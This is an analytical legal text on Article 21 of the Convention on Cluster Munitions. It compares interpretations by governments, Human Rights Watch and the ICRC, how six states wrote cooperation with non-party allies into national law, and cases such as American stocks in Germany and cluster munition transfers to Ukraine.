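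The preamble expresses a determination "to put an end for all time to the suffering and casualties" that cluster munitions cause. Human Rights Watch argues that letting parties plan strikes or pick targets for an ally is incompatible with this aim. Testimony on the Canadian government's position, also on openparliament.ca, drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that the convention's purpose is a universal ban, and that Article 21 served this purpose as a "necessary transition provision" that allowed numerous states to join while they still had to work with non-parties. The preamble does stress that it is desirable for every state to join.

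Canada's argument is a good reason to have a cooperation clause but a weaker reason to read it broadly, because a state could also have joined under a clause that protected only incidental help. Nothing in the text makes the clause transitional. The convention has unlimited duration, and the permission to work with a particular non-party ends only if that state joins.

Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows interpreters to consult the drafting record and the circumstances in which states concluded a treaty. They may do so to confirm the treaty's meaning, or to determine it when it is still ambiguous or would lead to an absurd or unreasonable result. Article 21 is ambiguous enough to allow this, but the record from Dublin contains support for both sides.

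Two facts favour the exception reading. Britain and Canada refused to replace "Notwithstanding" with "Without prejudice to", presumably because they thought the change would matter. Côte d'Ivoire regretted that the final text did not fully end complicity between parties and non-parties, according to the conference's *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). Two other statements count against that reading. Iceland described the contents of paragraph 4 as "some examples" that did not allow departures in other respects, and Norway said the article "does not create loopholes", as Human Rights Watch reports.

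These are the views of individual delegations, and the conference never explained the wording. The negotiators had settled most of it in private. The revised draft of the article circulated on 27 May 2008 but was not discussed in that session, according to the *Summary Record of Thirteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). O'Ceallaigh presented the complete treaty the next day without an article-by-article debate. He said only that the provision on non-parties went further than some had wished and fell short of what many said they needed. The circumstances of the negotiation don't settle the meaning either, because American pressure on allies helps to explain why the clause exists but not how far it extends.

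Under Article 31, interpreters also consider any later agreement among the parties about a treaty's meaning, and any later practice that establishes such agreement. The parties have not agreed on the meaning of Article 21. Human Rights Watch said in 2011 that most states that had expressed a view rejected the exception reading, but many had not expressed a view. For an earlier survey, it wrote to 165 governments and 41 replied. A British minister told the House of Lords in 2025 that he was satisfied the Human Rights Watch reading gave no grounds for a successful legal challenge to British forces.

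The disagreement resurfaced in 2026 during preparations for the convention's review conference. The June draft of the review document said that the parties' regular meetings had consistently condemned all use of the weapon, and that this put the "normative clarity" of Article 1 ahead of the "interpretative ambiguity" of Article 21. The United Kingdom (2026) objected on 1 July that this new sentence appeared to undermine Article 21, which it called "integral and essential" to the convention. Human Rights Watch (2021) had already argued that condemning all use would help parties fulfil paragraph 2 of the article.

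The version of 17 July dropped the sentence, so the chapter on attracting new parties no longer mentioned Article 21. A draft action plan of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), issued the same day, still condemned use "by any actor and under any circumstances", so it was evidently easier to find acceptable wording about the weapon than about Article 21.

Parties can take a dispute about interpretation to their regular meetings or to the International Court of Justice, in accordance with the Court's statute. Without a ruling, the most defensible reading is probably between the two. The word "notwithstanding" and the limit on requests suggest that the clause excuses some conduct that a broad definition of assistance would cover. Paragraph 2 makes it hard to believe that the clause also excuses deliberate help with a particular cluster munition strike.

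### The Red Cross position

The ICRC, which attended the Dublin talks as an observer, takes roughly this position. In its 2012 paper, it accepts that a party's role in a joint operation may associate it with an ally's use, stockpiling or transfer of cluster munitions. It also accepts that national laws may contain exceptions for such operations, but says governments must interpret those exceptions very narrowly.

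The paper treats Article 21 as a single set of obligations, so that a party cannot rely on the permission in paragraph 3 without also working to discourage use under paragraph 2. From this duty, and from the convention's object and purpose, the ICRC concludes that five kinds of conduct are inconsistent with the treaty:

- transporting cluster munitions;
- specifically requesting others to use them;
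- ordering their use, as distinct from passing on an order;
- allowing others to stockpile them on territory under the party's jurisdiction or control;
- training others to use them.

Supporters of the exception reading would have to reject much of this list. Paragraph 4 does not mention training or an ally's stockpiles, and it forbids requesting cluster munitions only when the party alone controls the choice of munitions. The ICRC does not include that condition, so in its view an air controller who specifically asked for cluster munitions would act inconsistently with the treaty even if the ally made the final choice.

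The ICRC is also more cautious than Human Rights Watch. It does not claim that the assistance ban applies in full to every joint operation. The activities it lists as its main concern are direct involvement in the use, possession, stockpiling and transport of the weapon. Passing an order down a chain of command could well count as a proximate contribution to a strike under the Human Rights Watch definition, but the ICRC does not list it. The ICRC says that its list is incomplete and admits that it lacks detailed knowledge of how multinational operations reach decisions. Its paper does not bind any government, but it shows that one can reject a broad exception without treating all help as a breach.

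The ICRC urges caution about broad exceptions because they contribute to the continued use of cluster munitions. It adds that they can make it harder to persuade more states to join the convention, by creating the impression that some states have given up the weapon themselves but remain directly engaged in its use by others.

### Six acts in a joint operation

The table shows how the three positions apply to common forms of military cooperation. The clarification column is based on Human Rights Watch's definition and examples, and the exception column is based on the assumption that paragraph 4 is a complete list.

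| What the party does | Exception reading | Clarification reading | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuels an ally's aircraft | Lawful | Forbidden if it proximately contributes to a cluster munition strike | Not listed |
| Shares target data | Lawful | Forbidden if it identifies targets for cluster munitions | Not listed |
| Calls for air support | Lawful, unless it expressly requests cluster munitions and has exclusive control of the choice | General call lawful; request for cluster munitions forbidden | Specific request inconsistent with the treaty |
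| Transports an ally's cluster munitions | Lawful, unless this counts as "transfer" | Forbidden | Inconsistent with the treaty |
| Agrees to rules of engagement that allow cluster munitions | Lawful | Forbidden | Not listed |
| Trains an ally to use cluster munitions | Lawful | Forbidden | Inconsistent with the treaty |

Whether a party may refuel allied aircraft is less certain on either reading than the table suggests. Suppose a party's tanker refuels ten allied aircraft in one night and one of them is carrying cluster bombs. The fuel may have contributed to a strike, but the crew may not have known about the bombs. On the clarification reading, it is unclear whether this is banned assistance, because the convention does not specify whether a party must know what it is assisting, or how closely its help must be connected with the banned act. Ireland's position would protect a crew whose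 help was inadvertent or only remotely connected with the strike.

If Article 21 is read as an exception to Article 1, Article 1 does not prohibit refuelling the aircraft, even if the party's commanders knew about the bombs. But paragraph 2 still requires best efforts to discourage use, and refuelling the aircraft without objecting would be hard to reconcile with that duty. If the commanders objected and the ally went ahead, the text does not specify whether they could then supply the fuel.

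Sharing target data raises the same problem, though the attack often comes later. A party might enter the position of an enemy artillery battery into a shared database, and an ally might decide hours later to attack it with cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch objects to identifying targets for cluster munition attacks. That objection clearly covers choosing an aim point for a planned cluster munition strike, but much less clearly covers routine intelligence that an ally could use with any weapon.

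The legality of calls for air support remains uncertain because the convention does not define "exclusive control". In the Canadian lawyer's example, the aircraft arrives with its weapons already chosen. But if an aircraft carries both cluster bombs and ordinary bombs, the pilot might ask the controller which to drop. The controller then makes the choice, although the pilot could refuse. If the pilot's power to refuse means that the controller lacks exclusive control, the restriction will hardly ever apply, since an ally can nearly always refuse. If the controller has exclusive control despite that power, picking the cluster bombs breaches the convention on both readings.

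The clarification reading also has a difficulty when soldiers on the ground are under fire and the aircraft has only cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch counts calling in a cluster munition strike as assistance. Virgil Wiebe's test depends on whether the soldier controls the tactical decisions after the call, so it might excuse a soldier who only accepts what the ally has sent.

Whether a party may transport an ally's cluster munitions is uncertain mainly on the exception reading. Paragraph 4 forbids a party to "transfer" cluster munitions itself. Article 2(8) defines transfer as involving, "in addition to the physical movement" of the weapons into or from national territory, the transfer of "title to and control over" them. If both elements are necessary, a party could fly an ally's bombs to a base abroad without transferring them, because the ally would own them throughout. If movement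 across a border is enough, the flight is unlawful even on the exception reading. On the clarification reading, carrying the bombs would count as prohibited assistance however transfer is defined.

Rules of engagement are easiest to judge when they expressly authorise cluster munitions. Coalition rules might instead not mention particular weapons and leave each country to apply its own restrictions. A party that accepted such rules would not have expressly approved cluster munitions, but would have left its ally free to use them. Human Rights Watch's definition of assistance includes some omissions, in particular a state's failure to take responsibility for matters under its control. Whether that covers an omission in a coalition's rules would depend on how much influence the party had over them. On the exception reading, the party may accept the rules, but paragraph 2 would still require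 it to raise the issue with its ally.

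## How have governments written the clause into national law and policy?

Article 9 requires criminal penalties, so every government had to decide when its soldiers would commit a crime by working with a non-party ally. Britain, Australia and Canada adopted defences or exceptions that cover even deliberate help with an ally's cluster munition strike. New Zealand protects soldiers who merely take part in a joint operation, and Norway has no written exception. Ireland's statute is closer to Britain's than Irish policy suggests, though campaigners often cite Ireland as another strict country.

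These laws determine only whether a soldier can go to prison at home. The soldier's country may still have broken the convention, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty.

### Britain

The UK's *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010* makes it a crime to use, produce, acquire, possess or transfer a cluster munition, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and the offences apply to British nationals anywhere in the world. Section 9 gives a defence to people whose conduct took place "in the course of, or for the purposes of" a joint military operation or other defence cooperation. The defence applies only if at least one of the other states is a non-party and the activity could involve conduct that the convention forbids to parties.

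The defence covers only offences listed in a schedule to the Act. These include possessing cluster munitions and helping someone else use, possess or transfer them, but not using, producing, acquiring or transferring them oneself. A defendant who helped with use or transfer must also show that only a non-party's forces were to carry it out, or that there was good reason to think so.

A British pilot on exchange with an American squadron is therefore not allowed to drop a cluster bomb, but may help plan the strike. The pilot is probably also allowed to fly American cluster bombs between foreign bases. The Act defines transfer as selling, hiring out, lending or giving away the weapons, moving them into or out of the United Kingdom, or agreeing to do so. A flight between two foreign bases would normally count only as possession, which the defence covers.

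The explanatory notes to the *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act* (2010) describe section 9 as giving effect to Article 21(3), and quote all four limits in Article 21(4). The Act has no provision on the last limit, which concerns express requests. Asking an American pilot to drop cluster munitions would amount to encouraging or inducing their use, an offence listed in the schedule. Under the Act's wording, a British officer who made such a request could apparently raise the section 9 defence even if British forces had exclusive control over the choice of munition.

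Section 7 protects anyone who neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the conduct they assisted might involve a cluster munition. Only people who knew or had reason to suspect therefore need Section 9. They include both a soldier under fire who knows that an ally's aircraft sometimes carry cluster munitions and a staff officer who picks targets for a cluster strike. Supporters of the clause in Dublin had talked mostly about cases like the soldier's.

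Prosecutors would also face procedural obstacles. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A minister's certificate is conclusive on facts about whether an operation was joint, and no case can start in England and Wales without the attorney general's consent.

### Australia

Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Cluster Munitions Prohibition) Act 2012* punishes assistance with up to ten years in prison, but only if the other person goes on to commit the banned act and the helper intended it. In assistance cases, the defence for joint operations in section 72.41 can therefore matter only to people who intended their ally to use, make, keep or transfer cluster munitions.

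When a Senate committee examined Australia's bill, the chair asked whether Australian personnel in joint operations could help non-parties use, produce or stockpile cluster munitions. According to the committee's chapter *Interoperability*, Greg Manning of the Attorney-General's Department replied, "So yes—it can." The Scoop report *Australia adopts new law banning cluster bombs* attributes three examples of such help to the Department of Defence: jointly planning cluster munition strikes, providing intelligence for them, and refuelling the aircraft that carry them out. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic told the senators that Australians could "load and aim the gun" so long as someone else pulled the trigger. The committee was still satisfied with the bill, partly because the first two paragraphs of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions would require Australia to discourage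 use of the weapon.

Australian law should be clearer about whether an Australian on exchange commits an offence by personally dropping a cluster bomb. The defence in section 72.41 does not cover acts connected with the use of the weapon by "the Commonwealth", meaning the Australian state. A defence lawyer could argue that when an Australian in an American squadron drops the bomb, the United States is using it, not Australia. Defence officials told the Parliament of Australia that personnel would be barred from "physically firing, discharging or releasing" cluster munitions. They had told an earlier inquiry that Australians should be neither first nor last in the chain of command when an ally uses them. These rules are clearer than the statute, but a government can change military doctrine without going back to parliament.

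### Canada

The Parliament of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) has the most detailed exceptions. Section 11 lets military personnel and federal public servants do the following when working with a non-party:

- direct or authorise an activity that may involve the ally's use of cluster munitions;
- expressly request their use, if the choice of munitions is not within the exclusive control of the Canadian Forces;
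- acquire or possess cluster munitions, or move them between foreign countries, while on exchange with the ally's forces.

It also lets anyone involved in the cooperation transport the ally's cluster munitions, or help another person use them if that person commits no offence by doing so.

Canada's original bill would also have let Canadians on exchange use cluster munitions themselves. Members of parliament removed the word "using" before the bill became law, so a Canadian officer on exchange may authorise an American cluster strike but may not carry one out. The words "acquiring" and "possessing" stayed in, although Article 21(4) does not authorise a party to acquire cluster munitions or to stockpile them itself. The government could answer that an officer on exchange acquires them for the ally, not for Canada.

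Turcotte, Canada's chief negotiator in Dublin, called the bill "the worst of any country" that had joined the convention, in a statement quoted on openparliament.ca. The opposition wanted to delete clause 11 and rely on the wording of Article 21. Elizabeth May's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act (Bill S-10)* records her exchange with Lois Brown, who spoke for the government. May, a Green member of parliament, proposed removing at least the part that lets Canadians help an ally use cluster munitions. Brown replied that the United States was Canada's closest ally and that Canadian troops should not face criminal charges for working with it.

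Brown also read out New Zealand's law as a precedent, according to openparliament.ca's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014). The precedent is poor because New Zealand excuses only participation, while Canada excuses authorising, requesting and aiding a strike. In later committee testimony on openparliament.ca, Heidi Hulan defended section 11, saying that "these provisions" were probably responsible for the breadth of the convention's membership. Article 21 may have had that effect, but Canada's own exceptions cannot have, because 84 states had ratified the convention before Canada's parliament finished with the bill, according to a June 2014 speech on openparliament.ca.

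### New Zealand, Norway and Ireland

New Zealand's *Cluster Munitions Prohibition Act 2009* applies to anyone who "in any way assists, encourages, or induces" a banned act, restoring the words "in any way" that the convention had dropped. The maximum sentence is seven years. Under section 11(6), members of the armed forces do not commit an offence "merely by engaging" in operations or exercises with a non-party capable of doing what the Act bans. A New Zealander on exchange could work in an American headquarters or fly missions with other weapons. Helping to plan a cluster munition strike or carrying the bombs would go beyond merely engaging in the operation.

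The Act also makes it a separate offence to expressly request cluster munitions when New Zealand's forces have exclusive control over the choice of munitions. This leaves some doubt about requests in other cases, but they would still normally count as inducing use, and the general offence contains no exception for them. Human Rights Watch (2015) considers section 11(6) unnecessary but recommends it as a possible model for governments that want a written provision. New Zealand offered other countries similar wording in a model law circulated at a meeting of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2011).

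Norway's law, adopted as the Stortinget's *Odelstingsbeslutning nr. 4* (2008), bans using, making, acquiring, storing or transferring cluster munitions in breach of the convention. Violations and complicity in them carry up to two years in prison, or up to six months if negligent. The law has no defence for joint operations, so the limits of liability depend on how the authorities interpret complicity. The parliamentary foreign affairs committee explained in its *Innstilling fra utenrikskomiteen om lov om gjennomføring av Konvensjonen om klaseammunisjon* (2008) that Norway may take part in operations where a non-party uses cluster munitions, and that acts with only a remote and indirect connection to that use are not criminal. But Norwegian troops may not do anything the convention bans or ask their partners to do it. There is no list of acts that count as remote, so a Norwegian officer would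 have to judge.

Section 6 of Ireland's *Cluster Munitions And Anti-Personnel Mines Act 2008* makes it an offence to assist, encourage or induce an offence. Section 7 exempts people from this when they are planning or conducting operations either in a United Nations force that includes both Irish troops and personnel from a non-party, or on an official posting or secondment in which they work with a non-party. The only limit is that they may not expressly request cluster munitions when the choice is within "his or her exclusive control". An Irish officer on such a posting could therefore help plan an American cluster munition strike without committing the section 6 offence.

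In a November 2008 debate in the Oireachtas (2008), the Irish government explained the provision with an example in which an Irish peacekeeping contingent comes under attack and calls for air cover, and an ally responds with cluster munitions without the contingent's knowledge. It called this very unlikely and described the provision, in Irish, as a just-in-case measure. The section as drafted covers far more than that example. Yet Ireland maintained in 2009 that any deliberate assistance is inconsistent with Article 21. The statute is compatible with that position if it only spares soldiers from prosecution and the government still considers itself bound not to order such help.

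### What an officer on exchange may do

The table compares how the six laws apply to an officer serving abroad with a non-party's forces. It covers only criminal liability in the officer's home country, and military orders may be stricter.

| Country | Drop a cluster bomb | Hold or carry the ally's cluster munitions | Help to plan a cluster strike | Expressly request one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Crime | Defence available, except for moving them into or out of Britain | Defence available | Defence apparently available in all cases |
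| Australia | Barred, according to the government | Defence available if they are not Australia's | Defence available | Defence available unless Australia has exclusive control of the choice |
| Canada | Crime | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless Canadian forces have exclusive control |
| New Zealand | Crime | Crime | Crime | Crime if New Zealand's forces have exclusive control, and probably otherwise |
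| Norway | Crime | Probably a crime | Crime unless the connection is remote and indirect | Crime, on the committee's account |
| Ireland | Crime | Crime | No offence on an official posting | No offence on such a posting, unless the officer has exclusive control |

Ireland differs most from Britain and Canada on possession, because its exception lifts only the ban on assistance and leaves the ban on possessing the weapons in force. On requests, the Irish Act is more permissive than it looks. Its test is whether the individual making the request controls the choice of munition, rather than whether the state party does, as in the convention, and a soldier radioing for help rarely has that control.

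### Transit, foreign stockpiles and the count of opinions

Governments also had to decide what visiting forces may bring with them. In Britain, members of a non-party's visiting force have a defence for possessing cluster munitions or moving them in and out of the country only if a minister has authorised that state to do so. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom* profile, ministers said in March 2010 that transit "would not in itself be prohibited", but that they would be reluctant to permit it. Australia's section 72.42 requires no ministerial authorisation and allows foreign forces to keep cluster munitions on bases, ships and aircraft in Australia while cooperating with Australian forces. New Zealand's Act applies to everyone in the country and has no exception for visiting forces.

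Norway treats the transit of cluster munitions as banned assistance. It also told researchers in 2012 that letting another state stockpile them on Norwegian territory would be contrary to the convention, according to the Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2015) for Norway.

For about a decade the Monitor counted 35 parties and signatories that considered both transit and foreign stockpiling banned. In 2024 it removed Germany, whose law forbids moving cluster munitions into, out of or through the country, after reports about American shells stored at a base there. The Cluster Munition Coalition announced the change to the parties that September, which leaves 34 if nothing else on the list changed. The Monitor has named Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden as holding that neither is banned. It has named only Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan as believing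 that Article 21 can override the ban on assistance during joint operations.

The Cluster Munition Coalition told the same meeting that a majority of parties and signatories appeared to agree with it on these questions. Thirty-four is well under half of the convention's more than 100 parties, so on transit and stockpiling this can only be a majority of the governments that have taken a position. Most parties have not taken one, and many of those have no close military ties with a country that uses the weapon. Few governments disagree with the coalition, but several that do are among the parties most likely to have staff in an American headquarters when the question comes up.

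### The House of Lords in June 2025

Lord Godson raised the legal risk to British forces in the House of Lords on 9 June 2025. According to Hansard, he asked whether the government was too optimistic in relying on Article 21 at a time of "Russian lawfare", meaning the use of legal claims as a weapon. He cited the 2010 study by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic. The minister dismissed the risk, saying that British law set out clear rules on cooperation and had worked since 2010. Lord Browne suggested that the 45 words of Article 21(3) were a sufficient answer, and the minister agreed.

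These replies deal with the easier question of whether British personnel could be prosecuted at home. Section 9 and the attorney general's role in prosecutions protect them well in England. But the Act is no defence to a claim by another party that Britain has broken the convention, and quoting paragraph 3 does little to settle a dispute about what it means. The minister offered no argument against the study's reading. He relied on fifteen years without a successful challenge, which is some evidence of low risk but may only show that nobody with standing to complain has wanted to.

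Britain's detailed instructions to its forces are also hard to examine. UnHerd (2023) described a directive from the head of the armed forces that stayed public only after the Information Commissioner's Office intervened. The directive bans British nationals from using cluster munitions anywhere, but cites Article 21 as allowing British forces to keep operating with states that have not joined the treaty.

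### One headquarters, several criminal laws

Suppose an American commander asks a team led by a Canadian, with members from Britain, New Zealand and Norway, to plan a strike with cluster munitions. All four of their countries are parties to the treaty. The Canadian may direct the work and the British officer may choose aim points. The New Zealander would risk seven years in prison for doing the same job, and the Norwegian would risk two. If the Canadian passed the task to the New Zealander, the order would be lawful under Canadian law but would require the New Zealander to commit a crime.

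Location can matter as well as nationality. If the team works at a base in Norway, Norwegian criminal law may apply to the British officer too, and the agreement on the status of visiting forces would determine which country could prosecute.

Coalitions usually handle these differences through national caveats, in which each government tells its partners what its personnel will not do. The Irish government promised in 2008 to use caveats, rules of engagement and codes of conduct to keep cluster munitions out of any mission it joined. That gives the whole coalition a common rule, but only if the non-party accepts it. Otherwise, the commander can assign the task to personnel from the country with the most permissive law. A strict statute then keeps a country's own officers out of the strike, but makes the strike less likely only if no one else on the team can do the work or the objection persuades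 the commander to choose another weapon.

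## What have parties done when an ally used, stored or moved cluster munitions?

As far as researchers outside government can tell, no party has used cluster munitions since states adopted the convention in May 2008. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) recorded no reports or allegations of new use by any party, even though the parties include former users such as Britain, France and the Netherlands. The finding is unchanged in Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the next edition. Parties have also destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions.

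The 2026 edition reports that cluster munitions were used in May 2026 in northern Mali, which is a party to the convention. Researchers could not confirm who was responsible (Human Rights Watch, 2026). If a force allied with the Malian government used them, Mali would face the same questions about assistance that Britain faced over Yemen.

This record is strong evidence about the use of cluster munitions but much weaker evidence about help given to allies. The Cluster Munition Coalition has no inspection powers and relies on public information. People can photograph the fragments a cluster bomb leaves, but a planning meeting leaves no such trace. In 2025 the coalition wrote that no party had engaged in any prohibited activity since 2008. That is hard to reconcile with its view that the convention bans transit, because the same report describes American cluster munitions crossing Germany.

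Yemen is the best-documented case of a party working with an ally that used cluster munitions. The Saudi-led coalition used at least seven types there in at least 23 attacks between 2015 and 2017. Saudi Arabia promised to stop using the British-made BL755, but not the other types. British ministers denied that their officers had any part in using the weapons, which left open whether Article 21 would have allowed the officers to do more.

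### American stocks on parties' territory

Britain failed in Dublin to get a provision on hosting foreign bases into Article 21, so the convention has no express rule about an ally's stocks on a party's soil. Information about what happened to American stocks comes partly from official confirmations and partly from leaked American cables. German opposition members cited several of these cables in questions to their government, which are printed in the Bundestag's *Die Haltung der Bundesregierung zu Streumunition* (2024). The government did not confirm the cables' reported contents.

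| Place | What happened to American cluster munitions | Documented part played by Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Removed in 2010; a cable reportedly put 2,500 of them in storage caves | None |
| Britain | Removed in 2010 | None, after Britain gave up its demand for hosting language |
| Diego Garcia | Reportedly exempt from the removal because they were on American ships; present position unknown | None |
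| Germany | Artillery shells still there in July 2024 | Reportedly discussed in private in 2008 |
| Italy, Japan and Spain | Stored there in the past, according to cables; present position unknown | None |

Norway and Britain got the same result, although Norway considers foreign stockpiling contrary to the convention and Britain does not. According to the German questioners, Britain told the United States to remove its stocks by 2013 instead of 2018, when the convention's eight-year limit for Britain to destroy its own stocks would expire. The British government seems to have treated American stocks on its mainland much like its own, but with a shorter deadline.

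According to a 2009 cable that the questioners cited, the munitions at Diego Garcia, by contrast, could stay because they were aboard American ships, although each case of storage needed special permission. Keeping the munitions on ships rather than ashore makes little difference to their military value, since a ship in the lagoon can supply the island's airfield.

American cluster shells were still in Germany in July 2024, almost 14 years after the convention entered into force, although Germany should have been an easier case than Britain. The Cluster Munition Coalition lists Germany among at least 38 parties and signatories that do not accept Article 21 as a way around the assistance ban, and German law bans transit. Three countries are a small sample, but they suggest that a government's reading of Article 21 poorly predicts what it will ask of an ally.

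### From Miesau to Ukraine

On 7 July 2023, the United States announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells filled with submunitions. Ukrainian forces were firing the shells within a few weeks. By October 2024, the United States had announced at least six more transfers of cluster munitions, including ballistic missiles that carry up to 950 submunitions each. It did not disclose how many weapons it sent.

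Members of the German parliament soon asked whether any of these weapons had come from American depots in Germany. The government replied in September 2023 that it knew nothing beyond media reports, according to the Bundestag's *Lieferung von Streumunition an die Ukraine und die Haltung der Bundesregierung* (2023). On 19 July 2024 it referred another group of questioners to the same answer.

Six days later, the German broadcaster ARD reported that the US Army was keeping cluster munitions for Ukraine at its Miesau depot in Rhineland-Palatinate. An army spokesman had confirmed in writing that the depot held two types, the M864 and the M483A1, according to *US military stockpiles cluster munitions in Germany* (2024). The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, told the reporters he knew nothing about storage or transport. ARD found that shells from Miesau had been crossing Germany and Poland on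 their way to Ukraine since July 2023. Poland is not a party to the convention, so only Germany had duties under it.

It is unclear how much the German authorities could have known. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch reports in Responsible Statecraft's *US sending cluster munitions to Ukraine via Germany* that the army spokesman told ARD that German forces receive "documentation of the contents of the shipments". The government had told parliament that American forces applied to make 4,053 notifiable road transports in 2023, but that the data did not show whether any carried cluster munitions. Permits for military flights with dangerous cargo did not show this either. The shipping name on an application covers several kinds of ammunition, and applicants do not have to give the exact type.

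Both accounts may be true, since papers can list a load as artillery ammunition without identifying the shells. Germany could still have asked its ally directly, but the government refused to say whether it had, citing the confidentiality of the talks. The convention leaves open whether its ban on assistance covers only knowing help. If it does, a government has a reason not to ask what a load contains.

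In a brief legal explanation, the German government said that it fully respected its obligations, and that the convention was not a universally binding arms control treaty and imposed its prohibitions only on parties. The United States was therefore free under the convention to move its own shells, but the explanation does not address Germany's own duty not to assist.

Wareham's fuller explanation is that, under the agreement governing American forces in Germany, American stocks on American bases do not count as being under German jurisdiction and control. This would explain why Germany did not treat the shells as stocks it had to destroy, since that duty covers only munitions under a party's jurisdiction or control. The explanation is less convincing for convoys on German roads. The assistance ban also has no such limit, so a party can breach it by helping with weapons it does not control.

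The German government did not publicly rely on Article 21(3) to justify storage or transit. The evidence that the article mattered comes from the cables cited in the parliamentary questions. According to the questioners, German officials told American counterparts in 2008 how they planned to apply Article 21. They indicated that German help in maintaining the US stocks might raise questions, but did not ask for the stocks to be removed. Another cable reportedly records an assurance that the United States could keep storing and transporting cluster munitions in Germany. The government declined to comment on either conversation. If the cables are accurate, Germany took a more permissive position in private with the United States than it did in public.

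Germany had given Ukraine howitzers and five MARS II rocket launchers, and members of the German parliament asked whether Ukraine might use them to fire cluster munitions. The government said it had no information that this was happening. According to the questioners, Germany required Ukraine to respect international humanitarian law but did not expressly forbid it to fire cluster munitions from German weapons. That requirement would not rule out such use, because international humanitarian law does not ban cluster munitions as such for a state that has not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

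No party seems to have challenged Germany formally. Article 8 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets parties ask one another to clarify doubts about compliance. The convention's July 2026 draft review document recorded no formal compliance concerns under Article 8 since the 2021 review conference. That passage was in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not yet agreed, but it is consistent with the governments' public statements, which criticised the United States for sending the weapons and did not criticise Germany.

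### What allies told Washington and Kyiv

The Cluster Munition Coalition lists 22 countries whose leaders expressed concern about the American decision to send cluster munitions. They include Australia, Britain and Canada, three of the four parties that believe Article 21 can override the assistance ban. The fourth, Japan, is not on the list. Australia, Britain and Canada criticised an ally in public even though they read the permission to cooperate broadly.

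It is harder to say whether these statements satisfied the best-efforts duty in Article 21(2). Expressing concern is an effort, but a small one for a close ally with regular access to American officials. The transfers continued for more than a year, which does not prove a breach but gives no sign that the allies pressed the point hard.

Germany's public statements were mixed. Its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said that Germany "opposes sending cluster munitions to Ukraine". The president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, said that Germany was right to oppose the weapons but could not, in the current situation, block the United States from sending them. Members of parliament reported that the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had declined to comment on the delivery.

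The members then asked whether Germany had used its best efforts under Article 21(2) to discourage the United States from using cluster munitions. The government replied that it worked for a worldwide ban and had no evidence of American use in Ukraine. On a literal reading this was a fair answer, because paragraph 2 mentions only use, and the United States was supplying the weapons for others to fire. But Ukraine is also a non-party, so Germany had a duty to discourage it from using cluster munitions, whoever had supplied them. When asked whether it had raised the matter with Kyiv, the government again cited confidentiality.

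The wider condemnation of cluster munition use in Ukraine is similarly weak evidence that governments have tried to discourage their allies. The coalition counts at least 41 states that have condemned such use in United Nations bodies. One of them is Ukraine, which has used the weapons itself and does not deny it, so at least some of these statements must have been aimed only at Russia. Such statements are easy for a government to make about an enemy, though they may still help the norm against the weapons.

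Article 21's documented role in the Ukraine case was mainly through its second paragraph, which members of parliament used to question their government. The answers also show that the paragraph achieves little when a government treats its efforts as secret, because outsiders cannot tell whether it objected repeatedly in private or did nothing.

### The dispute over condemning all use

The dispute over whether to condemn every use of cluster munitions is the clearest case of governments openly relying on Article 21. At their first two annual meetings, in 2010 and 2011, the parties condemned use "by any actor" and added that the weapons caused unacceptable harm to civilians. Nobody formally objected. The declaration from their first review conference, in Dubrovnik in 2015, was blunter, condemning "any use of cluster munitions by any actor" and calling such use contrary to the "spirit, aim and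 letter" of the convention.

Human Rights Watch reports that Australia, Britain, Canada and Lithuania entered reservations to this passage. Australia argued that the wording did not allow for the cooperation that Article 21 expressly permits, and Canada called it inconsistent with the article. Lithuania worried about its effect on the "interoperability clause". Britain objected that the declaration might discourage other states from joining.

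The objectors largely got their way from 2016 to 2019, when the final reports of the annual meetings condemned any use by any actor "in conformity with Article 21". Cuba and Nicaragua insisted on a footnote recording their view that the added phrase was ambiguous and contrary to the convention's spirit. Article 21 does not make any use lawful or unlawful, so it is unclear what condemning use "in conformity with" it would mean.

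An October 2020 draft for the second review conference, which ended in 2021, dropped the reference and had the parties condemn use "by any actor under any circumstances". According to the Cluster Munition Coalition, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Lithuania argued forcefully against an unequivocal condemnation and cited Article 21.

Human Rights Watch replied that a political declaration would not stop anyone from taking part in joint operations, since allies often work together despite different policies. It also argued that refusing to condemn an ally's use of cluster munitions was hard to reconcile with the duty to discourage it. Both points seem right. Paragraph 3 permits military cooperation, and a government can cooperate with an ally while publicly disapproving of one of its weapons. In 2019, the parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, including Australia, Britain and Canada, condemned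 all use of antipersonnel mines.

The objectors may have had a better reason than the ones they gave. If the parties jointly declare every year that every use violates the letter of the convention, critics could cite these declarations as a later agreement on its meaning against a government that helps an ally use the weapon. Governments that rely on the exception reading therefore had some reason to keep Article 21 in the text, even if the condemnation created no new duty.

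The 2021 conference expressed grave concern about the increase in civilian casualties from repeated and well-documented use. Germany's later description of the parties' common position suggests how they managed the disagreement. According to members of parliament, in questions printed by the Bundestag, Germany joined the other parties in condemning, in accordance with the aim and provisions of the convention, every use of cluster munitions. The 2020 draft had opened its condemnation with a similar phrase. Those provisions include Article 21, so the article's supporters could read the phrase as covering it, while critics could be satisfied that nobody had named it.

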